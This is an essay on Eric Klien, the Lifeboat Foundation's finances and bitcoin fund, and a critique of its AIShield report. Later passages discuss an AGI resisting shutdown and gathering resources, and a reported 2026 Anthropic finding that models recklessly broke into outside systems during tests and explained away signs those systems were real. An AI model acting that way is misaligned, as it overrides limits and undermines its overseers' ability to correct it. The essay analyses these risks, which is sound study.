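# Eric Klien, the Lifeboat Foundation and its AIShield program

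## Eric Klien and the founding, programs and finances of the Lifeboat Foundation

The Lifeboat Foundation is a small American nonprofit in Gardnerville, Nevada. Eric Klien, a software and web-hosting entrepreneur, founded it in 2002 and still runs it as president. It aims to protect humanity from existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples include an engineered plague that kills everyone or a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, but not a war that kills millions and leaves the survivors able to rebuild.

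Artificial intelligence is one of the existential threats on the foundation's list, but in 2002 very few organizations treated it as one. The best known was the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000 and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence changes the world too much for present models to forecast. Most versions of the idea involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a human can. Yudkowsky and the institute promoted Friendly AI, an AGI whose designers have made sure that its effect on humanity is good. Unfriendly AI is an AGI whose goals or side effects harm humanity, whether or not anyone intended harm. While the institute worked only on AI, Klien's foundation took on every existential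 risk at once. Klien came to the field from business and Libertarian politics, not from research.

### Klien's career

Most public information about Klien's working life comes from the Lifeboat Foundation's biography of him, *Eric Klien*. According to it, he worked for Time Trend Software, a stock-analysis company, from 1986 to 1991, built up a modest wage by trading stocks, and retired to Las Vegas in 1991. He had been a cryonicist since 1989. Cryonicists arrange to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Klien served on an investment advisory board of Alcor, a cryonics organization. An older version of the biography, also titled *Eric Klien*, describes him as "deeply involved in cryonicist politics" for a time, a detail missing from the newer version.

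In 1992 he worked on the campaign of Tamara Clark, a Libertarian candidate for the State Senate. According to the biography, he started the Atlantis Project the next year because of his disgust with election fraud and his interest in Libertarian philosophy.

His later businesses were more conventional. He sold his interest in an online matchmaking service to Match.com, contributed to an employee-scheduling venture, and launched a web-hosting company, Colossus, in May 1995. He also created the site thelist.com, which Colossus sold to the publisher Mecklermedia. He set up the Lifeboat Foundation after the September 11 attacks but kept running Colossus for another three years, until he sold it in October 2005 and began working for the foundation full time.

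### The Atlantis Project

The Atlantis Project is the only part of Klien's career before 2002 that outsiders described in any detail at the time. In February 1994 Matthew Ghio told the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for people interested in cryptography and privacy, that a group in Las Vegas was trying to build a floating city in the Caribbean. The city was to become an independent nation called Oceania, with a limited government and a constitution that protected the use of cryptography, among other rights. Hayden (1994), in *Re: Atlantis Project/Oceania*, replied that it sounded good "in a utopian sort of way" and joked that the United States would bomb it.

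Another message in the thread, also headed *Re: Atlantis Project/Oceania* (1994), described the planned platforms, which were to be three-acre concrete hexagons with hollow centers to make them float. The writer recalled projections of a $1 billion cost and 20,000 to 30,000 residents, or about $33,000 to $50,000 per resident. That is little for a home plus a share in a harbor, a water supply and a power station at sea. The writer was also unsure how the residents would earn a living. Cryptographic software might not bring in much, an electronic bank would need an expensive mid-ocean connection, and utilities would have only a small local market. The remaining options were gambling, drugs and other tourism.

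*No Man Is An Island*, by a sympathetic satirist who writes as Deuce of Clubs, gives a fuller account. In this version, Oceania was to be a movable island of 100 to 1,000 acres in international waters, about fifty miles off Panama and outside the hurricane belt, with its first inhabitants due by the end of 1995. Deuce of Clubs liked the idea but expected that a tax haven with secret banking and casinos would attract criminals, who would in turn attract the police of larger countries.

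The project produced documents and publicity but never began building a platform. Klien had flags and passports made. io9's *Ephemerisle Is Waterworld With a More Realistic Budget* credits the concept to Klien and an architect, Jim Albea, who planned a horseshoe-shaped harbor. In December 1994 Klien advertised a website with the constitution and laws, color pictures, animations, and instructions for getting a passport. A list member forwarded his notice as *FWD: Oceania WWW site announcement* (1994).

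Wayne Gramlich, the software engineer who later co-founded the Seasteading Institute to pursue the same kind of floating settlement, criticized the order of work. According to io9, images of Oceania had inspired him. "You don't even have the technology and you have a constitution?" Gramlich told Baxter (2025), in *Seasteading is making a comeback*. The complaint is fair, though one could defend the constitution as the cheap part of the project and the part most likely to attract people who would then pay for the rest.

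Klien's biography claims the project received worldwide coverage, and Deuce of Clubs mentions coverage in *Details*, *PC Magazine* and on Art Bell's radio show. Atlas Obscura's *The Dream of Building Floating Cities is Dragged Down by Reality* reports that it got little mainstream press and that much of it was mocking, such as a 1994 *Miami Herald* article that called the place "Pleasure Island."

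Accounts of why the project ended differ. On its own website, which io9 quoted, the project said it ended in April 1994 because of "lack of interest." Atlas Obscura attributes the end to technical problems and the billion-dollar estimate. *Re: Oceania & related matters* (Hughes, 1998) quotes a correspondent who remembered that it had "failed financially." Deuce of Clubs, who had talked with Klien a few months before writing, gives the most specific account and is probably the best witness. In that account, poor management and "blue sky" laws ended the original project, and Klien was deep in debt and trying to revive it. Blue sky laws are state securities laws that require promoters to register an investment before selling it to the public, which is a serious obstacle to raising a billion dollars from enthusiasts.

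The attempted revival would also explain why activity continued after the official end in April. A fifth issue of the project's newsletter, the Oceania Oracle (1994), went out on November 12. It contained almost nothing about building an island. Instead, it had a long letter about reorganizing businesses on constitutional lines, a supporter's appeal for work, and a request for reviews of *The Millennial Project*, Marshall Savage's book on colonizing the galaxy, which the Atlantis Project was selling. By 1997 Deuce of Clubs judged the project "dead in the water."

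### Strategy and shields

Klien's next organization, the Lifeboat Foundation, returned to the idea of space colonies as a last line of defense. The mission statement in its *FAQ* commits it to "encouraging scientific advancements" and to helping humanity survive the misuse of genetic engineering, nanotechnology, and robotics and AI. Its main method is to speed up defensive technologies, such as new ways to fight viruses or stop hostile nanomachines, so that they arrive before the dangers they are meant to meet. The foundation also allows for relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up or withholding a dangerous technology or piece of knowledge, but only where it "might be feasible." If all this fails, self-sustaining space colonies, the lifeboats of the foundation's name, would keep some people alive.

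The first step is difficult because defense and offense often need the same research. A laboratory that learns to build nanomachines to hunt other nanomachines, for example, also learns skills that could be used to build harmful ones. So the plan depends on someone judging, case by case, whether to accelerate a technology or relinquish it, and the mission statement includes no test for making that decision. Klien put far more weight on the colonies in a 2007 essay about what he called the "Religion of Science."

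The foundation calls each program against a particular kind of threat a shield. AIShield deals with unfriendly AI, and NanoShield with grey goo, hypothetical self-replicating nanomachines that consume the biosphere. The foundation also lists an AsteroidShield, a BlackHoleShield, a seed preserver and space habitats. In 2007 it absorbed the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, a group that wanted to keep a disaster-proof record of human civilization on the Moon. Such an archive is a more modest backup than a colony, since it would serve survivors on Earth who had lost their libraries and records, but it was still far beyond what the foundation could pay for.

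In a 2010 *New York Times* article by the journalist Ashlee Vance, Sonia Arrison, a writer who sat on one of the foundation's advisory boards, described it as "basically a Website, that raises money for various things." Vance wrote about the foundation again in "Guardians of the Apocalypse," published in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in December 2011, and found it unclear how far along any of the projects was. Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, later examined several of the shields by name in *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go* and found no public proof of development on any of them.

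The foundation's completed work is smaller in scale and mostly unrelated to the shields. It publishes books, including *Visions of the Future* (2015), an anthology of science fiction and futurist essays that the *Financial Times* reviewed. It gave a $1,000 prize for fiction about interstellar travel in 2013, and in 2018 it paid to fly 3D-printed classroom satellites on a high-altitude glider for the group Teachers in Space. Vance reported that most of the foundation's money had gone to supporting conferences and publishing papers. It has also released free software for making personalized bitcoin addresses, which has no obvious connection with survival. A volunteer group could be content with this work, but none of it is a defense against an asteroid or an unfriendly AI.

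### Income and spending to 2011

The budget largely explains the gap. Vance put total donations by late 2011 at over $500,000, from individuals and from corporate programs that match employees' gifts. Annual tax returns show a budget of about $50,000 a year from 2007 to 2009, a good deal of it spent on publishing, though they do not identify the publications. Donations fell to about $36,000 in 2010, then revenue reached $50,200 in 2011.

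Those five years total less than $250,000. If Vance's total is right, more than half of it must date from before 2007, when the foundation had only a part-time president for most of the time. A single large gift would make that possible, but the later returns do not support it.

The 2010 return also fits poorly with a budget devoted to conferences and papers. Of the $36,000, $25,000 went to contractors, $6,500 to rent, about $4,000 to miscellaneous costs and around $100 to printing. The return does not break down the contractors' fees. Two of the three accomplishments the foundation reported for the year were a website design, at $4,000, and educational videos, at $600. The return lists Klien as working 60 hours a week without pay.

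Klien did receive compensation in 2011, which the return lists as $29,800. This was modest for a full-time president, but it was about three-fifths of revenue and left some $20,000 for everything else. A single engineer would have cost more than that, so the shields in those years could only have been places to collect and discuss ideas, not engineering programs.

### The bitcoin fund

In 2013 the foundation came into much larger sums of money. That March, holders of large bank accounts in Cyprus lost a large part of their deposits under the terms of an EU–IMF rescue. In its appeal for bitcoin donations, *Bitcoin Endowment Fund*, the foundation called this the key event that turned it toward bitcoin, which it praised as money backed by algorithms instead of governments. It wanted most of its funding to come in bitcoin, and it urged other nonprofits to hold their bitcoins as an endowment instead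 of spending them. It proposed eventually using the fund for cryptography projects, arguing that a surveillance state like that of *1984* could itself become an existential threat.

By early April, *Fast Company* was reporting $72,000 in bitcoin gifts and pledges. In September, the Lifeboat Foundation's *World's first bitcoin endowment fund nears one hundred thousand dollars* (2013) announced a pledge of 500 bitcoins from Brian Cartmell, an internet entrepreneur. Two months later, the foundation's *World's first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars* (2013) relied on the same pledge. Bitcoin had traded at around $125 in September and was above $700 by the second announcement. At those prices, both totals correspond to between 600 and 800 coins, so the fivefold rise came from bitcoin's higher price, not from new donors. The foundation did not make clear how much of the pledge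 it already held.

The foundation did receive more coins. Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation's donations are a blast from crypto past* traced the foundation's published addresses and counted over 1,100 bitcoins and about 190 ether received in all. Even at the price of November 2013, 1,100 bitcoins were worth around $800,000, more than the roughly $500,000 Vance had counted for the foundation's first decade. Bitcoin later traded at many times that price, so the size of the fund depended almost entirely on when the foundation sold.

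Protos has been asking what happened to the money since 2021, when its weekly roundup, *Lifeboat Bitcoin fund, El Salvador loan, Chia warranty ploy*, carried an item on the fund. Its article on where the donations go reported that the listed wallets held almost nothing and that nobody knew where the coins were. Its later article tracing the addresses reported that the foundation still had significant holdings, and that coins sent to addresses with exchange labels such as "Coinbase" and "Binance" often ended up in other Lifeboat addresses. Both reports can be true if the foundation moved its coins out of the addresses it had advertised. An empty wallet is not evidence of misuse, but the foundation has not published an account of what it sold or spent. Outsiders can't reconstruct one from the blockchain, which doesn't show what an owner does with coins after transferring them to an exchange.

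Earlier donors to the foundation included the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Protos describes most recent donors as businesses such as divorce lawyers, injury attorneys and casinos, which presumably want a link from the foundation's website to raise their search rankings. The donor list is not wholly reliable. It credits the cryptocurrency developer J.R. Willett with a gift of under $5, but Willett told Protos that he never gave anything.

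### Tax status

Protos also reported that the foundation had been on the Internal Revenue Service's auto-revocation list since 2020 and had last filed paperwork in 2016. The IRS automatically revokes the tax-exempt status of organizations that fail to file an annual return for three consecutive years. This requires no finding of fraud, and many small charities lose their status because their officers neglect the form. After a revocation, donors can no longer count on deducting their gifts, but the foundation's donation page continued to describe all gifts as tax-deductible "to the fullest extent of the law." Protos asked the foundation to verify its status but had received no answer by publication.

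The foundation appears to have regained its tax exemption. Gudsy's *Lifeboat Foundation*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, lists the organization with the same tax number, 80-0034805, as a 501(c)(3), the standard type of American charity, with tax-deductible donations and a ruling date of August 2024. An organization founded in 2002 would normally have a much older ruling, so the date is consistent with the foundation having lost its exemption and applied again.

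The IRS keeps an organization on its auto-revocation list after restoring its exemption and adds a reinstatement date to the entry. The foundation's presence on the list therefore proves that it lost its exemption in 2020, but not that it lacks one now. Protos still treated the exemption as lost in its later article, but the foundation most likely regained it in August 2024. The evidence for the reinstatement is a directory entry, which is weaker than the IRS record and does not show whether the reinstatement applied retroactively to gifts made in the years between.

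Reinstatement would not supply the missing financial records. Protos found no filings after 2016, so there are no public returns to compare with the wallets for the years when the foundation's bitcoins could have gained the most value.

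## What the AIShield program proposed

AIShield, the foundation's program against unfriendly AI, consists of a web report of a little over 2,000 words, a chatbot and an appeal for donations. Cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, information scientist Daniel Berleant and computer scientist Alexey Potapov wrote the report, *AIShield*, with other, unnamed members of the foundation's Scientific Advisory Board. Klien is not a named author, so the report shows what his foundation chose to publish but is only indirect evidence of what he thinks. The report's license lets anyone copy and alter the text, and the foundation invites suggestions by email.

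### Dating the report

The report is undated, and its parts were probably written years apart. In August 2006 the foundation launched its first four programs, BioShield, InfoShield, NanoShield and Space Habitats. None of them dealt with AI, though KurzweilAI's *Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk programs* (2006) mentioned eleven others in planning. In late 2006, Wikipedia's article on the foundation still described a program on AI risk as "in the works." By November 2011 *Fast Company* was listing unfriendly AGI among the threats the foundation's programs addressed, so the first version of AIShield probably appeared between late 2006 and November 2011.

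The present wording is later. The report calls the Singularity Institute MIRI, a name the institute adopted only in January 2013. An editor could have updated the name in an old sentence, but another passage bases an argument on the "increasing concern by Elon Musk and others," which points to 2014 or after, when Musk's warnings about AI became widely known. Either someone added that passage later or the whole report is that recent.

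The slogan at the top, "The best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI," may be newer still. A June 2025 copy of *AIShield* on the foundation's Italian subdomain doesn't include it, though that copy may have been out of date. No earlier version has been found, so it is unclear who wrote which part.

### The prototype

The foundation's entry on Monoskop, a wiki for the arts and media, lists board members as of 2016 and repeats a more ambitious claim, that the foundation "is working on a prototype Friendly AI." The foundation announced this prototype, a chatbot called Interactive Friendly AI, on April 6, 2015, citing recent concerns about AI from Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak (Lifeboat Foundation, 2015). It complained that most Friendly AI research "just produces papers," and hoped that a program people could talk to would attract public interest and yield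 algorithms for later Friendly AI projects. At launch, one AI ran on the foundation's site and another ran elsewhere.

On *Interactive Friendly AI*, the page that hosted the chatbot, the Lifeboat Foundation advised visitors to spell correctly and type one sentence at a time. It planned to add many AI engines, which users could switch on and off to compare approaches. Two key goals were to develop empathy and to build datasets that show a peaceful, cooperative world is better than a violent one.

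The foundation defines a Friendly AI as a kind of AGI, and a chatbot that worked best with one sentence at a time was nowhere near that. Improving how it behaved in conversation would have taught researchers little about making an AGI safe. The chatbot is easier to defend as public education, which was the other half of the plan. The foundation also asked for help from scientists working on goal-directed agency, autonomous decision making and self-modification. There was negligible danger in this on a small charity's website, but it was an odd request for a safety project, because a capable machine that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself is close to what AIShield is meant to guard against.

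The foundation's pages on AIShield and the chatbot mention no grant, research paper or experimental result. NanoShield, by contrast, had a fund for a named study by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, according to the foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008). Around January 2025, almost ten years after launching the chatbot, the foundation was asking donors to "help us begin the early steps in constructing an AIShield."

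### Empathy and equal rights

The AIShield report begins by endorsing Friendly AI as the best defense and supporting "initiatives like" MIRI's proposal for it. The report does not explain how a Friendly AI would defend anyone, but it says that people would have limited ability to counter a superhuman AGI. Presumably another AGI on humanity's side would have a better chance. It would have to be built in time and be at least roughly as capable as its opponent.

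Bach and colleagues consider empathy a key element of Friendly AI. They want designers to build AGIs that "feel our pain and share our hopes," but do not explain how to build empathy or check that a machine has it. Yudkowsky's original proposal, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), went much further into design. It described the features and cognitive architecture a benevolent AI would need and analyzed how its psychology was likely to differ from a human's.

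The AIShield proposal then argues that the first AGI will probably not be friendly. One reason is that self-awareness may arise by accident, for example from interactions between complex subsystems on the internet, before anyone has planned for it. The other is that most developers are not trying to build Friendly AI. The second reason is much better. A machine could conceivably be self-aware without having general intelligence, or have general intelligence without being self-aware. But if most projects ignore friendliness, the first to succeed will probably be one that ignored it, whether or not its machine is self-aware.

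This is a problem for the slogan, because a defense that arrives after the first unfriendly AGI may come too late. In the meantime, the program proposed treating AGIs and animals well. Under the proposal, people would grant AGIs rights equal to those of humans, since AGIs denied such rights would be less inclined to grant them to people after overtaking them. People would also question advanced systems frequently for signs of self-awareness, to avoid needless cruelty. One scenario in the proposal is an AGI that first emerges in a sex robot and feels that its owners have treated it as a sex slave. People would also treat animals better, including those on factory farms, as an example for AGIs to follow.

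Asking AIs whether they are self-aware is easy, but their answers would prove little. A programmer can make a simple chatbot claim to be self-aware, and a system trained on human writing can produce the claim because people so often make it. The AIShield proposal lists no signs that would settle whether an AI is self-aware.

Equal rights are riskier. If they included a right not to be switched off or altered, they would block the most obvious ways of correcting an AGI whose goals had gone wrong. Equal voting rights would be hard to apply to software that can copy itself. Legal scholars have since defended a narrower set of rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for harm. They argue that an AGI able to trade with people would lose something by fighting them. This incentive depends only on the AGI's self-interest, not its gratitude, but it would weaken if people eventually had little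 that an AGI wanted to buy.

### Malevolent goals, rogue AGI and unintended consequences

Bach and colleagues expect AGIs far more capable than humans within a few decades and describe three ways such a machine could do harm.

An AGI with malevolent goals carries out the terrible aims of its makers, such as a repressive dictatorship. The report calls this risk significant but "relatively easy to understand and to manage." This is one of its weakest judgments, since it doesn't explain how anyone would manage a dictatorship that controlled a superhuman AGI. Years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had taken the politics more seriously. In *SIAI critique* (2003), a response to the Singularity Institute's Friendly AI proposal, he argued that the corporations and governments building the largest AIs would choose the AIs' values, regardless of what their researchers preferred. He thought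 political action by the public would matter more than ever.

The AIShield proposal describes it as highly unlikely that a rogue AGI would turn on people out of human-like aggression, jealousy or ruthless self-preservation, as in much science fiction. It argues that human drives come from countless generations of evolution, not from intelligence itself, and that designers would have no reason to put "such pointless and dangerous features" into a machine. It makes an exception for human-machine cyborgs and computer simulations of the human brain, which might inherit those drives.

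They rank unintended consequences as the most important risk. For example, engineers might give an AGI the goal of eradicating malaria, expecting it to develop a drug or control mosquitoes, but it might instead eradicate all mammals.

The goal refers only to malaria. It would be fully satisfied if medicine eliminated the disease, but also if there were no mammals left to infect. An AGI that values nothing else has no reason to prefer the outcome with living mammals, so it would choose by speed, cost or certainty. Killing every host might well be more certain, since a drug campaign can miss a village and parasites can evolve resistance, so the AGI could choose it without any hostility toward the hosts.

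Engineers could add a rule against killing mammals, but the AGI might then sterilize them all or lock every person in a mosquito-proof room. Each new rule blocks only one bad solution. To fix the problem in general, the engineers would have to specify nearly everything people care about, because a malaria program could damage almost any of it.

Bach and colleagues concede that the malaria case may seem simplistic, and they add a harder one. If Plato had built a superhuman AGI, he would probably have told it to create the perfect Platonic society. A well-designed AGI would have done so and preserved that society forever. Plato would have been pleased, but humanity would have lost all the social progress since his time. Here the machine understands its instructions perfectly, but its maker asked for the wrong thing and nobody could ever correct him. Such a future would count as an existential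 catastrophe even if nobody died.

Almost any goal would also give an AGI two dangerous sub-goals, surviving and gathering resources. An AGI cannot finish eradicating malaria if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even without an evolved fear of death. More computers, money and laboratories would improve its chances, so it has a reason to acquire them, including from people who are using them for something else. An AGI that is building Plato's republic has the same reasons. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already published a general version of AIShield's argument in 2008.

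### Cooperation and competition

The second half of the report uses a different scheme, which divides the dangers into a cooperation paradigm and a competition paradigm. In the report's cooperation paradigm, AI is a tool that serves people, and the danger is that it serves them too well. Robots might replace human company until society and population collapse, strip the environment far more efficiently than people do, or remove the need to work until humanity deteriorates. In the competition paradigm, AIs have their own agendas. They might fight humans for the planet, remove its oxygen because oxygen is bad for robots, or take the form of grey goo. Both paradigms can apply at once, as when people order robot soldiers to fight other people.

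AIShield offers few concrete remedies. It suggests laws against certain human-like features in robot companions, and it calls for new economic systems to address environmental damage but does not describe them. On hostile machines, it admits that "we don't know how to do it" and calls for debate.

They derive all this from the premises that the Singularity is coming soon and that whatever can go wrong will. They expect present models to break down after the Singularity, so they conclude that nobody can call any danger likely or unlikely, and that people should identify as many dangers as possible and guard against them all. That is poor guidance for an organization with so little money. It also conflicts with the first half of the report, where they call human-like drives in an AGI "highly unlikely" and rank the risks by importance.

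### Inconsistencies

The authors contradict themselves most clearly on priorities. They call unintended consequences the most important risk and complain that "all too little research" has gone into it. Yet in the passage on malevolent goals, they write that the main focus today should be on people who deliberately give an AGI such goals, a risk they have just called easy to manage. They reason that Musk and others have reduced the danger of "Rogue AGI" by drawing attention to it, much as worry about the Y2K bug helped prevent a disaster in 2000.

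If plenty of people are already working on the largest risk, the next dollar may do more good elsewhere. That idea is sensible, but the paper's argument fails on its own terms. If "Rogue AGI" means a machine with human-like drives, as the paper defines it a few lines later, then the attention has reduced a risk the paper already treats as remote, and unintended consequences remain the top risk. If it means any AGI that escapes its makers' intentions, the claim that attention has dealt with it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about too little research. The Y2K comparison does not help much either. Worry about Y2K led directly to repairs because programmers knew what the bug was and how to fix it, whereas nobody had a comparable fix for AGI.

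Most likely, a later author inserted the Musk passage without revising the rest. The passage uses "Rogue AGI" before the report introduces the term, and it directly follows the sentence it contradicts.

The AIShield program's view of machine psychology is also inconsistent, at least on the surface. The program rejects the idea that an AGI would have human emotions, yet it calls for an AGI with empathy and expects it to return the respect that people show it. The call for empathy is easy to reconcile with the rest. If emotions do not come automatically with intelligence, designers can leave out jealousy and build in concern for others. Such concern might even solve the malaria case, since an AGI that felt people's pain would not kill them to cure them. It would help less in the Plato case, because an AGI that shared Plato's hopes would build Plato's society.

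The expectation of returned respect is harder to defend, because the authors apply it to AGIs that nobody designed to be friendly. Such a machine would have neither evolved social instincts nor engineered empathy, so it is unclear why it would return kindness. The expectation makes sense for brain simulations, which the authors treat as an exception, or for machines that learn their behavior from human examples, as today's language models partly do. The advice about factory farming seems to assume that kind of learning, but the authors never say so.

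Evidence could have settled some of this, but the AIShield proposal describes no experiment, design or test. A small experiment was affordable even on the foundation's budget. A programmer could have given a simple game-playing program a badly chosen score to maximize and recorded how often it exploited the mistake. This would have given other researchers a result to check, though it would not have solved the problem of unintended consequences.

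### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI, whose proposal AIShield supports, has since changed its plan. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript of a discussion with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own. He described MIRI's mission as "just go do it," which meant gathering people who could map the unsolved theoretical problems and finding the money to fund them.

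Ten years later MIRI had come to believe that researchers were very unlikely to learn how to align smarter-than-human AI in time to prevent human extinction, as its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The release of ChatGPT had also made governments and the public more willing to discuss the danger, so in 2023 MIRI turned mainly to policy and communications. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It kept some technical research, but Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment until it had enhanced human intelligence.

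When MIRI announced the change, one commenter predicted that it would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. MIRI has continued anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out draft terms that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people access to current, safe applications. MIRI's *Announcing* (June 2026) introduced a daily AI news service and reported on the institute's campaign for a global halt. The campaign has won a good deal of publicity, but no government has signed such an agreement.

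MIRI's policy is now a form of relinquishment, which the AIShield proposal never considers for AGI as a whole. In January 2026, two years after MIRI announced that it was putting its main effort elsewhere, the Lifeboat Foundation still listed AIShield as a current program and supported MIRI's "Friendly AI proposal."

### Evidence from 2026

The report's emphasis on unintended consequences has held up better than its plan. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined cases in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. It found recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and no evidence of goals beyond the task. That is closer to the malaria example than to a science-fiction rebellion, though the tasks involved hacking and the models had been told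 they were in a simulation. Anthropic also found that the models tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. Bach and colleagues did not anticipate this failure, and the malaria-fighting AGI in their example knows exactly what it is doing.

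## Klien's claims about technology and human survival

Klien did not sign the AIShield report, and he has published very little about AI under his own name. His main signed or quoted statements about technology are two interviews from 2002 and 2003, remarks in a student newspaper and a 2007 essay. They deal with terrorism, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and space stations. No signed statement by him on AI from 2025 or 2026 has come to light, and his current biography, in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*, contains no opinion on the subject.

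The foundation's forecasts about AI come from its unsigned, undated FAQ. One part describes the US government's online posting of the 1918 flu genome as recent, so it probably dates from around 2005 or 2006. Other parts are older, since several sentences match, word for word, the foundation's home page of February 2002, which Dickey (2002) copied to a mailing list of extropians, an early transhumanist group. The foundation was only weeks old then, so Klien presumably wrote or approved that text.

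### The forecasts

On the 2002 home page, the foundation predicted that by about 2020 technology would let "one evil or simply clumsy person" destroy all life on Earth. Its main example was grey goo, which it thought could kill everything in about two days. It put the "possibility of destruction" at 50% from terrorism, 25% from a lab accident and 25% from a malfunctioning anti-terrorism system. Those figures add up to 100%, so the foundation was probably assuming extinction would happen and estimating the likelihood of each cause. It also listed "uncontrollable AI" as a danger but gave it no percentage.

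Klien used the same date in Space N Stuff's *The Lifeboat Foundation* (2002), an interview for a space enthusiasts' website. Asked whether space colonies launched around 2020 would come too late, he replied that it would be "a close call." He cited a British Telecommunications timeline according to which terrorists might release bioweapons in as little as three years. No such attack had happened by 2005. The Oracle's *Group makes plans to explore life-like Earth on other planets*, a student newspaper story, gives the three-year figure without mentioning British Telecommunications, as if it were Klien's own.

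The Lifeboat Foundation was more careful in its FAQ. It wrote that molecular manufacturing, or building products molecule by molecule, "may become possible by 2020, or perhaps even sooner" and could set off a ruinous arms race. It no longer treated extinction as certain, and quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk was at least 30%. Nobody had built a molecular factory by 2020.

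The FAQ's forecast for AI, which it files under robotics, erred in the other direction. It said robotics could become dangerous "as early as 2035," but by 2026 AI models had already broken into outside computer systems during tests, as Anthropic reported. Those break-ins threatened nobody's survival, and the FAQ doesn't define "dangerous," so the date is defensible. It is harder to defend the foundation's expectation that nanotechnology would cause trouble about fifteen years before AI. That expectation shaped its priorities. The FAQ has separate entries on grey, green, red and blue goo, but its whole answer on protection against robotics is one sentence supporting the Singularity Institute's Friendly AI proposal.

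Klien's schedule for the colonies, which he called arks, was also a problem because they depended on the technology they were supposed to help people escape. The foundation planned to start a company by 2018 that would put the first ark in orbit 248 miles up. Klien told Space N Stuff that a self-sustaining ark would need at least "the primitive beginnings of nanotechnology" to repair itself. The plan was for others to pay the hundreds of billions of dollars to invent it and for the foundation to spend ten years adapting it. The foundation therefore expected the danger and the means of escape at about the same time. A delay in nanotechnology would postpone both the arks and the grey goo, but not an engineered virus.

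### Faster defense instead of a slowdown

The foundation argues for speeding up defenses because it considers slowing dangerous technologies "usually not feasible." According to its FAQ, preventing a nanotechnology arms race would require every government to accept a strict, enforceable agreement and full transparency. A single world government could impose such an agreement, but it might become an oppressor, and other governments would probably resist it. Governments can also be careless, as the foundation thought the United States had been with the flu genome. A treaty between states also might not stop a hobbyist. Because people have written thousands of computer viruses that do nothing useful, the foundation expected someone to make grey goo without a useful purpose too.

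These are reasonable grounds for doubting a general ban, but they support the alternative less well, because a defense also has to stop the hobbyist every time. The foundation wanted a $100 billion program against biological viruses and a nanotechnological "immune system" for the planet, called NanoShield. It admitted that NanoShield's owners might use it to oppress people, and that a software bug or hackers could turn it destructive. In 2002 the foundation had blamed a quarter of its predicted extinction on this kind of failure, and its example was a glitch in the nanotechnological shield that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. The FAQ calls NanoShield more sophisticated than Drexler's version because it would also have general defenses against unfamiliar threats. Those defenses might catch more attackers, but they don't make a bug less likely.

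The FAQ also includes a counterexample to its pessimism, Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American program that helped former Soviet states give up weapons. It praises the program and supports relinquishment in such cases. Such cooperation is easier with missiles and warheads, which inspectors can count, than with knowledge that fits in a file. That difference could have served as the test that the mission statement lacks.

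### Six million times the security

The FAQ claims that Earth would need security six million times as strict as a space colony's to have the same chance of survival. The foundation doesn't explain how it got this figure, but it equals Earth's population divided by that of one ark, using numbers from Klien's interviews. In 2003 he told Space N Stuff that stopping suicidal attackers would mean fighting "all six billion people on the planet," and each ark was to have 1,000 permanent residents.

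The division is based on a simple probability model in which each of N people independently has the same small chance p of causing a fatal disaster over some period. The chance that nobody causes one is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. Two populations therefore have equal chances of survival when Np is the same for both, so a population six million times larger needs a p six million times smaller.

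For example, suppose each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster during the period. An ark of 1,000 people then has about a 99% chance of surviving it. On Earth, with 6 billion people, the expected number of disasters would be 60,000, and the chance of having none would be practically zero. For Earth to reach 99%, each person's chance would have to fall to about 1 in 600 billion.

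The arithmetic is right, but it assumes everyone has equal means. Suppose only 10,000 people on Earth have the skill and equipment to destroy the world, and 100 people on the ark have the skill and equipment to destroy the ark. If each is equally likely to do it, the ratio is 100, not six million. Klien expected means to differ, since he wanted psychological tests for residents with access to dangerous technologies. An ark is also much easier to destroy than a planet. Someone who poisoned its air could kill everyone on board without nanotechnology.

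The risks from different people are not independent either. One measure, such as screening all orders for synthetic DNA, can lower the risk from millions of people at once, so making p six million times smaller need not take six million times as many guards. Uncertainty about the technology also applies to everyone at once. If there is a 50% chance that nobody can build a world-destroying weapon, Earth has at least a 50% chance of escaping one, however many people live on it.

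The figure of 1,000 residents is also an assumption. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Supplemental FAQ*, a questioner cites a NASA study's estimate that industry in space would need a population in the hundreds of thousands. The foundation replied that the study "must have been based on out-of-date technology." With 200,000 residents, the ratio would fall to 30,000. Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) imagines a few thousand survivors in a colony or closed shelter and looks for lessons in Antarctic bases, nuclear submarines and the International Space Station. All of these receive supplies from outside, which an ark could not count on after a catastrophe.

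The better argument for colonies is that they would fail separately. If all six billion people moved to six million arks and p stayed at 1 in 100,000, about 60,000 arks would fail and 60 million people would die. There would be as many disasters as in the model for Earth, but 99% of people would survive because each disaster would affect only one ark. The FAQ makes this point when it says that if a colony failed, the others would be left to learn from its mistake. The same point also answers an objection that Chen (2002) quoted on the extropians' list, that "all the possibilities of disaster go with you."

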